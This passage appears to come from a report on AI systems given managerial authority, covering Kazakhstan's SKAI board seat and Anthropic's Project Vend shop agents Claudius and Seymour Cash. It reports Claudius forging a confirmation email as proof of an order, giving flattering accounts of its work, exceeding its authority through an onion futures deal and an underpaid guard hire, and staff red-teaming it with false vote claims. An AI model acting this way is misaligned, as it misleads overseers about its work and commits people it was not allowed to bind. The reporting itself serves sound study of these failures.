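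The effect of SKAI's vote changed when another human joined the board in December 2025. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange, gave the board's new size as "eight people", including SKAI. If all eight vote, a proposal needs five votes to pass. When the seven humans favour a proposal by 4–3, a vote against it from SKAI makes a 4–4 tie, and the proposal fails unless the chairman has a casting vote. When the humans reject a proposal by 4–3, it fails even with SKAI's support. VITAL would have been in the same position as the sixth voter beside five humans.

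An AI system could easily have more influence by speaking than by voting. If four of six human directors oppose an investment and the system's analysis persuades two of them to support it, the investment passes 4–2 without the system's vote. Aghion and Tirole would call this real authority, which an observer or adviser can also have.

### Can a program be a director in law?

Delaware's rule that directors must be human excludes other companies as well as software. Hong Kong's Companies Ordinance is less strict and generally lets a private company have another company as a director, provided that at least one director is human. VITAL was neither a human nor a company, so it could not legally have been a director, whatever the fund called it. Setting up a Hong Kong company to hold the seat for VITAL would still have involved a person, because that company would have needed a human director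 of its own.

Kazakhstan seems to have a rule like Delaware's. A railway company that Samruk-Kazyna controls drafted a document in 2026 for a Hong Kong stock exchange listing. Its *Summary of the Constitution of the Company* includes the rule that "Only individuals may serve as members of the Board of Directors", and it bars directors from delegating their duties. The rule probably comes from Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, which the railway's charter must follow. Samruk-Kazyna states on its board page that it chooses its own directors under the same law. The special law on the fund, in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Article 8. Board of Directors of the National Welfare Fund Act*, lets the sole shareholder elect the board but makes no exception for software. SKAI's membership is therefore legally doubtful, and the fund does not appear to have explained how the rule allows it.

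The doubt about SKAI's election may never reach a court. Shareholders are the most likely to challenge an improper election, and Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. An invalid vote would also not affect a decision that the human directors had made 6–0. But if SKAI turned a 3–3 split into a 4–3 majority, anyone harmed by the decision would have a reason to argue that the board had never made it.

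IHC avoided the problem by giving Aiden Insight no vote. Tieto avoided it by putting its AI system on a unit's management team, where the rules about directors do not apply.

| Question | VITAL | Alicia T. | Aiden Insight | SKAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect without approval? | Nothing; at most one vote in six | Nothing known | Nothing | Nothing; one vote in seven, later eight |
| What can it commit? | Nothing by itself | No known budget | Nothing | Nothing by itself |
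| Who sets the goal? | The fund and the software's developer | Tieto | IHC and its developers | The fund and the model's developers |
| Who can overrule or remove it? | The human members | The unit's managers | IHC's board | The other directors can outvote it; the government can remove it |
| Who is answerable? | The human directors | Tieto and its managers | The human directors | Presumably the human directors |
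| What record is there? | A press release and interviews | The announcement | Press releases with some of its advice | Attendance, but no votes |

### Would a board gain anything from an AI member?

SKAI's one clear advantage is its record of the board's decisions since 2008, since the longest-serving human on Samruk-Kazyna's board joined only in July 2020. If the board had rejected a similar project in 2012, for example, SKAI could retrieve that decision and the reasons for it, even though no current human member was there. The Kazakh government also argues that accurate and independent analysis reduces the influence of "human factors". This is plausible because the prime minister chairs the board, and a human member might hesitate to raise an awkward figure.

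A formal seat could also put the AI system's opinion on record. Directors can ignore a report from the analysis department without leaving a trace, but if the minutes had to include the system's recommendation on each proposal, a shareholder could later see when the directors had gone against it and whether they had been right.

Neither advantage requires a vote, and a vote, unlike an opinion, makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a decision. A human director who votes carelessly or for personal gain may have to pay damages or may lose the right to sit on boards. SKAI has no money or career to lose. The Finnish law firm Castrén & Snellman takes the view that the people who made a decision remain responsible for it, whether or not the board used AI. If SKAI settled a 3–3 split, it would be hard to say who those people were, because the three who voted in favour could not have carried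 the decision alone and the other three voted against it.

Samruk-Kazyna's rules on conflicts of interest show how poorly a director's duties fit a program. Its directors must declare their conflicts and may not vote where they have one. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, and a human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom in this way would probably have to declare it. The fund's managers, whom the board supervises, presented SKAI and presumably control its instructions and data. They could therefore influence a vote on their own performance, even unintentionally, by choosing which documents the system reads.

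Counting SKAI's vote may also give its analysis too much weight. If two human directors follow SKAI's recommendation, its analysis has already affected two votes before SKAI casts a third. Samruk-Kazyna could keep most of the benefit by attaching SKAI's written opinion to each proposal, leaving the vote to the human directors, and publishing how often they disagreed with SKAI.

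## How did Claude do when it ran an office shop alone?

In spring 2025 Anthropic put a small refrigerator in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office and let an AI agent run it as a shop for about a month. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from early 2025, and Anthropic nicknamed it Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. Unlike SKAI, it had no human colleagues who could outvote it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published on 27 June, describes how the agent set prices, chose stock and lost money.

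Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built the shop and kept it stocked. It had already tested models on a simulated vending machine. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality*, its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said they adapted the simulation's code for the real shop in about three days. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), such projects aim to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. Anthropic also wanted to know whether a model could do useful economic work for days or weeks without a human stepping in.

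### The fridge and its instructions

The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets stacked on top of it and an iPad for self-checkout. The system prompt told Claudius that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. TIME, which saw the research before publication, reported that the shop started with a net worth of $1,000.

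The prompt also told Claudius that it had room to store about 30 of each product and should not order far more than that. It could pay Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock or inspect the machine, and ask them questions for free. Anthropic also told Claudius it could sell more than the usual office snacks and drinks.

Claudius had tools for searching the web, writing emails, keeping notes, talking to customers on Slack (a workplace messaging service) and changing the prices on the iPad. The notes were for facts that might drop out of its context window during a month of trading, such as its balance and expected cash flow.

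When one employee, for example, asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius searched the web and quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. To stock the drink, it would then email an order to a wholesaler and ask Andon Labs to put the cartons in the fridge. It would enter a price on the iPad without needing anyone's approval.

### What Andon Labs staged

Claudius had no direct contact with real suppliers. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs' staff answered its orders while posing as the wholesaler, which the model did not know. Other accounts differ slightly. Willison wrote in *Project Vend* that humans intercepted and reviewed the emails before contacting the outside world. Lewis-Kraus likewise wrote in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article about Anthropic, that messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs first.

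In *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson recalled an email from the agent that his company had stopped. The agent had written to someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to order "state of the art NLP algorithms" (language-processing software) for its vending machine, giving its budget as $1 million.

Customers paid real money for real goods, but the balance that Claudius saw was an entry in Andon Labs' database, not a bank account. Backlund said in the same interview that staff were involved whenever the agent wanted to make a big purchase. They were lenient, but they would have refused something like a $6,000 titanium cube. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) explained that the agent still had no way to make payments itself, so that it would always check with a human before buying.

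Claudius therefore had less power over buying than over selling. It needed approval for nearly every stock order, but it could set prices and give discounts on its own.

### What Claudius did well

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it reordered products when they ran low. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for special items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Pre-orders make a small shop less likely to end up with unsold stock because it buys only what someone has already asked for, but it can still lose money if it quotes too low a price.

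Claudius also refused harmful requests. Anthropic's staff tried to misuse it as soon as they could talk to it, asking for methamphetamine, medieval weapons and instructions for making dangerous substances. The part of the system prompt that Anthropic published doesn't list forbidden products, so the refusals probably came from the model's training. A human owner would not have to write a rule against each illegal product, which is an advantage in a shop that will consider stocking almost anything.

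### How the shop lost money

Under Claudius, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in five weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* gives the dates on Anthropic's chart as 13 March to 17 April 2025.

It missed some easy profits. One employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future decisions about stock. Before delivery costs, the sale would have earned:

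$100 − $15 = $85

This one sale would have made up about 40% of the month's loss.

Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. The increase was reasonable, but at an extra 45 cents each, the shop would have had to sell about 440 of the fruit to recover $200, and it had room for about 30. Claudius also charged $3.00 for a can of Coke Zero, which was free from the staff fridge beside the shop, and did not change the price when a customer pointed this out.

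The most revealing mistake was a 25% discount for Anthropic employees. As one of them told Claudius, about 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. If customers all bought similar amounts, the shop would take in this share of its listed prices:

0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.7525

The discount therefore cut prices across the whole shop by almost a quarter. If a drink cost the shop $2.00 and was listed at $2.50, the average customer would pay about $1.88, and the shop would lose 12 cents on each sale. Claudius would have had to raise its listed prices by a third to cancel out the discount.

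Claudius told the employee that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic said that learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase. Claudius may have failed to write its decision down, failed to look it up, or seen it and given in to the next customer anyway. Each fault would need a different remedy, but Anthropic did not publish the notes that could show which one occurred.

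Customers also bargained with Claude individually. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claude often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a complaint that a colleague had a discount code. Claude let people use codes to reduce prices it had already quoted and gave some products away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree.

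The shop lost the most money on tungsten cubes. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a surprisingly heavy metal, many others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without first checking what the cubes would cost, then ordered about 40 and sold most of them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reported that cube sales cut the shop's net worth by 17% in a single day in April. If the shop was worth $1,000 that morning, it would have lost $170 that day, which is most of what it lost over the whole month.

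Anthropic blamed the steepest fall on the chart on Claudius buying many cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid. Buying stock does not normally make a shop poorer, because it exchanges cash for goods of about the same value. The chart probably fell at once because the cubes were valued at the prices Claudius had promised its customers.

Poor tools may explain part of this loss. According to the December report, Anthropic later changed the inventory system so the agent could always see what it had paid for each item. In the spring, Claudius presumably had to find or remember that figure itself. But better records would not have helped with the Coke Zero, because a customer had already given Claudius the information it needed.

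For a time Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. This was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Anthropic did not say whether any payments were lost.

The agents were bad at budgeting too. Petersson described one that ran a real machine and had about $1,600. It tried to buy five items at around $500 each, and the software rejected the order because the balance was too low. The agent then bought three, the most it could afford, which left it with roughly $100.

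### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

It also complained about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an Andon Labs employee. Backlund had been answering its formal messages with very short ones. Claudius said it had called the company's main office to complain, and Backlund replied that it seemed to have hallucinated this, because Andon Labs had no main office. During the night, Claudius said it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

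On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It told one employee that it was already at the vending machine and would stay until 10:30. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Petersson recalled that Claudius at first insisted it was a real person. It then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

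Someone asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Neither company had planned one, but Claudius used the date to explain why it had believed it was human. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it to believe this as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled staff, apologised and went back to running the shop. Petersson said the episode lasted more than 36 hours, slightly longer than is possible on the dates Anthropic gave.

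Anthropic said it did not know what had set off the episode or how Claudius had recovered. It acknowledged that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, Claudius had discovered that it was communicating through Slack, although its instructions had said email.

In February 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, offered a partial explanation. It argued that a language model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, a large share of them human, and that later training teaches it to play one character, the helpful assistant. In this role, the model still draws on what it learned about humans, and it sometimes plays the assistant as if it were literally a person. The paper used the blazer message as an example.

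Their theory explains why Claudius described itself as a man in business clothes rather than as a machine, but not why this happened on 31 March rather than in the weeks before. The false claim may have spread because an agent's earlier messages are part of the text it works from. After Claudius had written about signing a contract in person, an offer to deliver in person was consistent with that. Petersson said the claim did pass from the exchange with Backlund into conversations with customers. He guessed that the notes of the invented meeting happened to cancel the effect of the earlier text, though he said he was no expert on this.

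The episode did the shop little harm, but the same behaviour could badly damage a larger business. Claudius promised deliveries it could not make and threatened to drop the only people who could restock its fridge. It also recorded a false event in the notes it relied on to know what had happened. Anthropic worried that if many businesses used agents built on similar models, those agents might all go wrong for similar reasons.

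### How much authority did Claudius have?

| Question | Claudius, spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Takes effect without approval? | Prices, discounts and promises to customers |
| What can it commit? | The shop's goods, and about $1,000 through purchases that Andon Labs carried out |
| Who sets the goal? | Anthropic and Andon Labs through the prompt; Anthropic through training |
| Who can overrule or remove it? | Both companies, before a purchase but usually after a price change |
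| Who is answerable? | Presumably the two companies |
| What record is there? | Slack messages, notes and accounts, of which outsiders have seen excerpts and a chart |

Claudius had delegated authority over prices, since an employee could pay a discounted price before anyone at Andon Labs had looked at it. The evidence for this authority is far better than for any held by Tang Yu or SKAI. The system prompt falsely called Claudius the owner of the machine, but Claudius did make a manager's decisions within its small shop. It had less formal authority over stock because humans carried out the purchases, but they rarely refused, so in practice it had most of the authority there too.

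Anthropic and Andon Labs could have stopped the losses at any time, but they let them continue to see what the agent would do, which cost them only $200. An ordinary shop owner would probably have cancelled the employee discount within days and lost less. The month therefore shows how Claudius behaved when nobody corrected its prices.

An owner checking the accounts would need to compare the agent's claims with the supplier's records, because the agent's own records might be unreliable. Backlund said in the August interview that the agent would tell a customer an order was on its way before contacting the supplier. When Andon Labs asked to see the confirmation for one such order, the agent wrote itself an email that looked like a confirmation and forwarded it as proof. Backlund hesitated to call this deception because he saw no clear bad intention.

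### Would anyone hire Claudius?

Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" if it were entering the office vending business. It also thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because many of the failures looked fixable and an AI would only have to compete with human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

The first conclusion is well supported. Backlund thought that any adult could run the simulated vending machine, and a person of ordinary competence would have accepted $100 for the Irn-Bru. The main weakness is that no human ran the same shop for comparison. Anthropic's staff were also unusually determined to trick the shopkeeper. Petersson thought this made the office less realistic than the simulation, while Backlund expected people to tease any AI they could chat with. But Claudius made some mistakes without being tricked, such as inventing a payment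 account and pricing a drink at $3.00 beside a free one.

The cost comparison is less clear. Suppose a human had run the fridge for two hours a week at $25 an hour. Five weeks of wages would come to $250, so if the human made $50 from trading, the owner would also have lost $200. By this measure Claudius was not hopeless, because a shop this small can hardly support a paid manager. However, Anthropic did not say whether the shop's net worth reflected Andon Labs' hourly fee or the cost of running the model. It probably did not include the hours people spent reviewing emails and arguing about Sarah.

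The second conclusion was a forecast, and the first phase could support only part of it. Some failures had obvious remedies. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have prevented most of the loss on the cubes, and fixed payment details would have prevented the problem with the false Venmo account. These remedies take decisions away from the agent, so they make the shop safer but are not evidence that the agent has become a better manager. Anthropic also could not promise a remedy for the identity episode, because it did not know the cause.

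The experiment also involved little middle management. Middle managers direct staff and answer to a superior, but Claudius had no employees to train or schedule and no boss to report to. Anthropic based its case on humans buying and stocking what the AI told them to. Those humans were the experimenters, who could ignore its instructions whenever they liked, and Claudius tried to replace them after some curt messages.

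Later results have supported the forecast, at least for everyday trading. By December 2025, newer models with better tools had made loss-making weeks rare, according to Anthropic's second report. They still needed a lot of human help to stock the shelves and resolve problems with customers. Petersson said in June 2026 that newer models had become less like assistants who do whatever a customer asks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is now an old model, and its losses are a poor guide to how current models would do.

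## Did an AI chief executive above the shopkeeper help?

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs made another AI agent, named Seymour Cash, chief executive above Claudius. Unlike Mika, Cash had managerial duties. It set the shopkeeper's targets and approved or refused its requests. The shop began to make money during this phase, but when Anthropic published the results on 18 December 2025, it suspected that the shop had done so "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

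### New models, tools and shops

Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions and improved the scaffolding, because it thought Claudius had done badly in the spring partly for lack of proper tools. It did not train either new model to run a shop, and it added no new defences against tricks.

Claudius now had a sales database to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Its stock list showed what it had paid for each item. It could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites, and payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering anything. A human still had to approve every purchase.

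Andon Labs also changed how the agent handled conversations. In the spring, a single agent jumped between Slack threads as messages arrived, sometimes with ten orders open at once. Backlund told Latent Space that the new version ran several branches of Claudius in parallel. Each branch handled its own thread and shared a little memory with the others, so customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

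The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", gained a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic opened the new sites because employees there felt left out, so the expansion is not a sign of commercial success. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods.

### Seymour Cash's targets

Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs added Cash because Claudius did not put the shop's finances first. The company therefore prompted Cash very firmly to pursue profit. Cash became chief executive after humans removed a staff member whom Claudius had mistakenly declared to be in that role.

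Cash had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel that Anthropic had created for the agents. In one message that Anthropic published, Cash praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75, or 208% of target, which puts the daily target at about $197. The message then gave a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, of which the shop had reached $2,649.20, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap is wrong:

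$15,000 − $2,649.20 = $12,350.80

The $63.55 error did no harm, but a spreadsheet would have done this part of the job better. Cash may have mixed sales totals from two different moments, or written down a plausible number without doing the subtraction.

The target was ambitious. Andon Labs reported at the end of August 2025 that its seven machines, in the offices of several companies, had sold a little over $14,000 of goods in total. Cash's target for one business over three months was higher than that.

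The same message required Cash's approval for all financial decisions and a margin of at least 50% on every price, so an item costing $2 had to sell for at least $4. The shop did not follow the margin rule for long, if at all. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart that shows branded hats selling at a 50% loss.

### Eight approvals in nine

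Anthropic hoped Cash would stop Claudius from giving discounts to anyone who asked. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But store credits doubled and refunds tripled, and a refund gives up all the revenue from a sale rather than the part lost to a discount.

Whether the shop gained depends on how much each kind of concession had cost before. Let *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* be the weekly cost of discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before Cash, and assume that the average size of each stayed the same:

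change in weekly cost = −0.8*D* − 0.5*G* + 2*R* + *C*

Anthropic published the relative changes in discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits but not the dollar amounts, so Cash could have either saved or lost the shop money overall. For example, if the shop had been losing $100 a week to discounts, $40 to giveaways, $40 to refunds and $20 to credits, Cash would have saved $100 a week on the first two and lost $100 on the others, for no net gain. Some of the extra refunds may also have been fair, since a shop with more orders has more late or missing ones.

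Cash also ruled on requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently. It denied more than 100 of them, but Anthropic found that it approved about eight times as many as it denied:

8 ÷ (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

That makes more than 800 approvals out of more than 900 requests. A high approval rate alone does not prove that a boss is weak, but Claudius kept asking after more than 100 refusals, and the growth in refunds suggests that many of the approvals were expensive.

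Backlund told Latent Space that Cash began as a tough chief executive who watched the margins but became less strict over time. Claudius would explain that a certain customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Cash would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Cash had the formal authority, but much of the real authority stayed with Claudius, who had talked to the customer and supplied the facts.

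### Talking all night

Staff sometimes woke up to find that Cash and Claudius had used the reporting channel to write to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius congratulated it in the same style. The two agents celebrated going from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" of business across four continents, although the shop had machines on only two.

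These conversations cost the companies money for computing and could distract the agents from their work. In its August report, Andon Labs described a similar team, for a client it did not name, in which two agents ran daily operations and a third was chief executive. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to deal with some refunds, the chief executive agent wrote of an "apocalypse" and created many useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs warned that agents in this state can stop using their tools efficiently.

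It also found that the talk of empires had not led to any attempt to gain power. Over several months, neither operations agent tried to overrule the chief executive or get around its decisions.

A likely cause is that the agents were responding to their own earlier messages, as Claudius probably did in the blue blazer episode. During the day, customers' questions and sales figures interrupt the conversation, but at night the context window fills with the agents' own enthusiastic messages. Petersson suggested to Latent Space that the agents then drift back towards acting like the helpful assistants they were trained to be, though he called this only a hypothesis. Researchers had already seen two copies of Claude drift into spiritual talk in tests that Anthropic described when it released the Claude 4 models. Firmer prompts eventually stopped the all-night conversations.

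### Why Cash shared Claudius's blind spots

Anthropic said Cash performed poorly because it and Claudius were the same underlying model. A prompt can tell one copy to be strict and the other to serve customers, but both keep the same knowledge and habits from training. If the shopkeeper tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the supervisor probably will too.

A supervisor catches fewer mistakes if it is fooled by the same things as Claudius. In a hypothetical case where Claudius makes a bad decision on 10 of every 100 requests, a supervisor that misses one bad decision in ten, whatever the reason, lets one through. A supervisor that is fooled by eight in ten of the things that fooled Claudius lets eight through and catches only two, though it costs as much to run and takes as long to consult.

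An exchange in the Andon Labs report looks much like this. A customer suggested that the shop stock gym membership cards. An operations agent said the idea could bring in over $500 a month "with zero risk" and promised a proposal within two hours. The chief executive agent repeated the figure and the claim about risk, and called the plan an "empire transformation". The operations agent had only just begun looking into the gym's prices, so neither agent had grounds for the figure.

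Using another company's model for Cash might not have helped much. Andon Labs had tried six models by August 2025 and found all its agents too eager to please. Nobody seems to have run Cash on a different model in the same shop, so the shared-model explanation is plausible but unproven.

Andon Labs found that a person could often get an agent back on track by reminding it of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plan was feasible. Cash sent many reminders about profit, but its published messages contain no question that would make Claudius check whether a plan was feasible.

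### Checklists and a separate job for T-shirts

Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times helped the shop more than Cash did. In the spring, when someone asked for a new product, Claudius tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its instructions required it to look up both before answering. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but Claudius could keep its promises more often. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" and counted the required checks among its most effective changes.

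The procedure works because it puts the supplier's price into the model's context window before the model writes a quote. Suppose a customer asks for a desk lamp, and the cheapest supplier charges $38 plus $9 for delivery. A model that answers immediately has to guess, and one that tends to please customers will probably guess low, perhaps $35. If it must open the supplier's page first, the $47 total is already in the text, and a quote of $35 becomes much less likely. The payment link then ensures that the customer pays before the shop buys the lamp. Cash, the AI chief executive, could not help in this way, because a second opinion from the same model adds no new facts about the lamp.

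These checks were only instructions, so Claudius could in principle have skipped the research, but it could not bypass human approval of purchases.

Clothius did better than Cash too. It had its own tools for putting images on products and ordering them. Its most popular item, a stress ball with Anthropic's logo, had a profit margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic credited the clear division of labour, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

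This is plausible because a model that handles fewer kinds of request has less irrelevant text to sort through. A later Andon Labs experiment points the same way. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent called Vendo took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists before a conference. Dozens of requests arrived at once, which led it to lose track of several orders and record purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

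But Clothius also had an easier business. Employees will pay extra for a hat or a ball with their company's logo, while they can compare the price of a canned drink with any shop's. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, the product that had ruined the first phase, though this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them. Anthropic did not say whether it subtracted the machine's price from the profit on the cubes.

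### The onion contract

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant. It had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, so it proposed the midpoint, $0.65, for 400 pounds, or $260 in all.

The shop would never have handled an onion. The engineer would buy them elsewhere in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference in cash. If onions cost $0.90 a pound by then, the shop would owe the engineer:

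400 × ($0.90 − $0.65) = $100

If onions cost $0.40, the engineer would owe the shop $100. The contract would protect the engineer against a rise in prices and leave the shop betting that onions would get cheaper. Cash set no limit on what the shop could lose and charged nothing for taking the risk. It also thought that the same arrangement could work for other goods.

Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that, according to Anthropic, bans such contracts. Cash apologised for the "initial overreach" and cancelled the plan. The Act's wording bans trading onion futures on an exchange, so a lawyer might dispute whether it covers a private deal between a shop and one customer. But the agents did not consider whether the plan was legal until a human raised the issue.

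The contract would have been a poor decision even if it had been legal. Anthropic had set up the agents to sell goods to office staff, and nothing in their published instructions allowed them to speculate on vegetable prices. The rule that financial decisions needed Cash's approval did not help, because Cash itself drew up the terms. The plan failed only because someone who knew an obscure law happened to be reading the conversation.

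### A guard at $10 an hour

The second overreach began when an employee reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius offered to message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and started to negotiate an hourly wage.

Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50. Claudius backed down and said the hire "would need CEO approval anyway". Given how Cash handled other requests, its approval would have been a weak safeguard.

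The plan made no commercial sense either. Forty hours at the illegal rate would have cost $400 a week, nearly as much as the revenue on the day Cash had praised for doubling its target. A cheap camera would have been a more sensible way to deal with a few missing snacks.

In both cases the agents exceeded their powers through conversation alone. They had no tool for signing contracts or putting people on a payroll, but an agent that can write messages can make offers, and the recipient may accept. Anthropic's employees knew this was an experiment, but an outside supplier or job applicant might reasonably have believed that the shop's chief executive could bind the company. A check on payments would catch such a promise only when the bill arrived.

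### Why did the shop become profitable?

The timing of the shop's profits suggests that Cash was not their main cause. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits only from October. At the end of August, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff, and that its team of agents with a chief executive had already worked together for months. That team was probably Cash's, in which case the shop had an AI chief executive well before it had reliable profits.

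The timing fits a better model more closely. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, just before the good weeks began. But the companies kept changing the tools, prompts and procedures throughout, and Anthropic admitted that even the line between the two phases was not clean. The customers changed as well. By the end, Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, and a shop with less demanding customers earns more without any improvement in its management. (Anthropic later brought in journalists from the Wall Street Journal as fresh testers.)

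So the improvement can't be credited to any single change. A fair test would have changed one thing at a time, which the new branches made possible. For two months, Anthropic could have put New York under Cash and left London without a chief executive, with the same model and tools in both. The experiment would have been small, and the two offices differ in size and taste, but it would have given better evidence of Cash's effect than comparing the shop before and after.

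### What Cash could decide

| Question | Claudius and Clothius | Seymour Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect without approval? | Quotes and promises to customers, within Cash's rules | Targets for Claudius; approval of concessions to customers |
| What can it commit? | The shop's goods; no purchases without a human | The shop's revenue, through refunds and credits; no purchases without a human |
| Who sets the goal? | Anthropic and Andon Labs, with targets from Cash | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
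| Who can overrule or remove it? | Cash and both companies | Both companies |
| Who is answerable? | Presumably the two companies | Presumably the two companies |
| What record is there? | Slack messages and accounts, published in part | Published excerpts and a count of its rulings |

Cash had the title of chief executive and some of the power that goes with it, while it is unclear whether Tang Yu's character or Mika had any such power. Cash gave up some of the shop's revenue more than 800 times, apparently without asking a human first, though Andon Labs' staff may have had to pay out the refunds by hand. But its power was mostly over the shopkeeper, another program, and it used that power to agree to the shopkeeper's requests.

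The arrangement has worked better since. In mid-2026 Backlund told Latent Space that the agents were running on the latest Sonnet model and had divided the work sensibly. Cash handled new projects, such as a proposed mystery box, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. Claudius was also less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it needed a strict boss less.

Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that the office machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. His company builds these machines, and he gave no figures for a human-run shop. But he told Latent Space that in the simulated version, models were still far worse than a decent human would be. Both opinions could be right if an office fridge leaves little room for a skilled manager to do better.

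By then the agents could also buy goods from Amazon through a web browser, which they could not do in December 2025. Soon afterward, Cash ordered Claudius not to buy a certain item because Cash would do it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message too late. It completed the purchase and cheerfully reported it just below Cash's order. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed and that they would have to talk about its job, though Claudius had not meant to disobey. Software that let only one agent at a time open a purchase would have prevented the problem without a chief executive.

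## How did staff and journalists take advantage of the AI managers?

Before Seymour Cash could start work as chief executive, Claudius lost control of the vote on the new agent's name. According to Anthropic, an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and it announced that Mihir had won the job.

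Petersson told Latent Space that one voter claimed to have the support of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and of every Apple employee. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for the voter's suggestion and called this revolutionary for democracy.

Accounts differ on how the human chief executive left. Anthropic said the project's overseers took control back and gave the post to Cash, whom they had already chosen for it. Petersson said the winner resigned the next day. Both could be true if the overseers asked for the resignation. Claudius could have avoided the trouble by counting the votes in the Slack thread instead of accepting people's claims about votes cast elsewhere.

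Employees also tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Cheap gold is more dangerous for a shop than cheap lemonade because customers can easily resell it. If gold trades at $4,000 an ounce and the shop sells it for $3,800, a customer can make $200 on each ounce and keep buying until the shop runs out of money. Anthropic mentioned only attempts, and a human had to approve every purchase, so the employees probably got no cheap gold.

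Anthropic's staff were having fun, but they were also red teaming, which means trying to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail. After many months they began to lose interest, and Anthropic looked for testers outside the company.

### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025 the journalist Joanna Stern agreed to host Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Her article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, describes a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side and a touch screen for payments. The cabinet had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on customers' honesty and a camera Stern had fixed on top. Stern unpacked the deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the stock. Claudius managed the rest, as it had in Anthropic's office.

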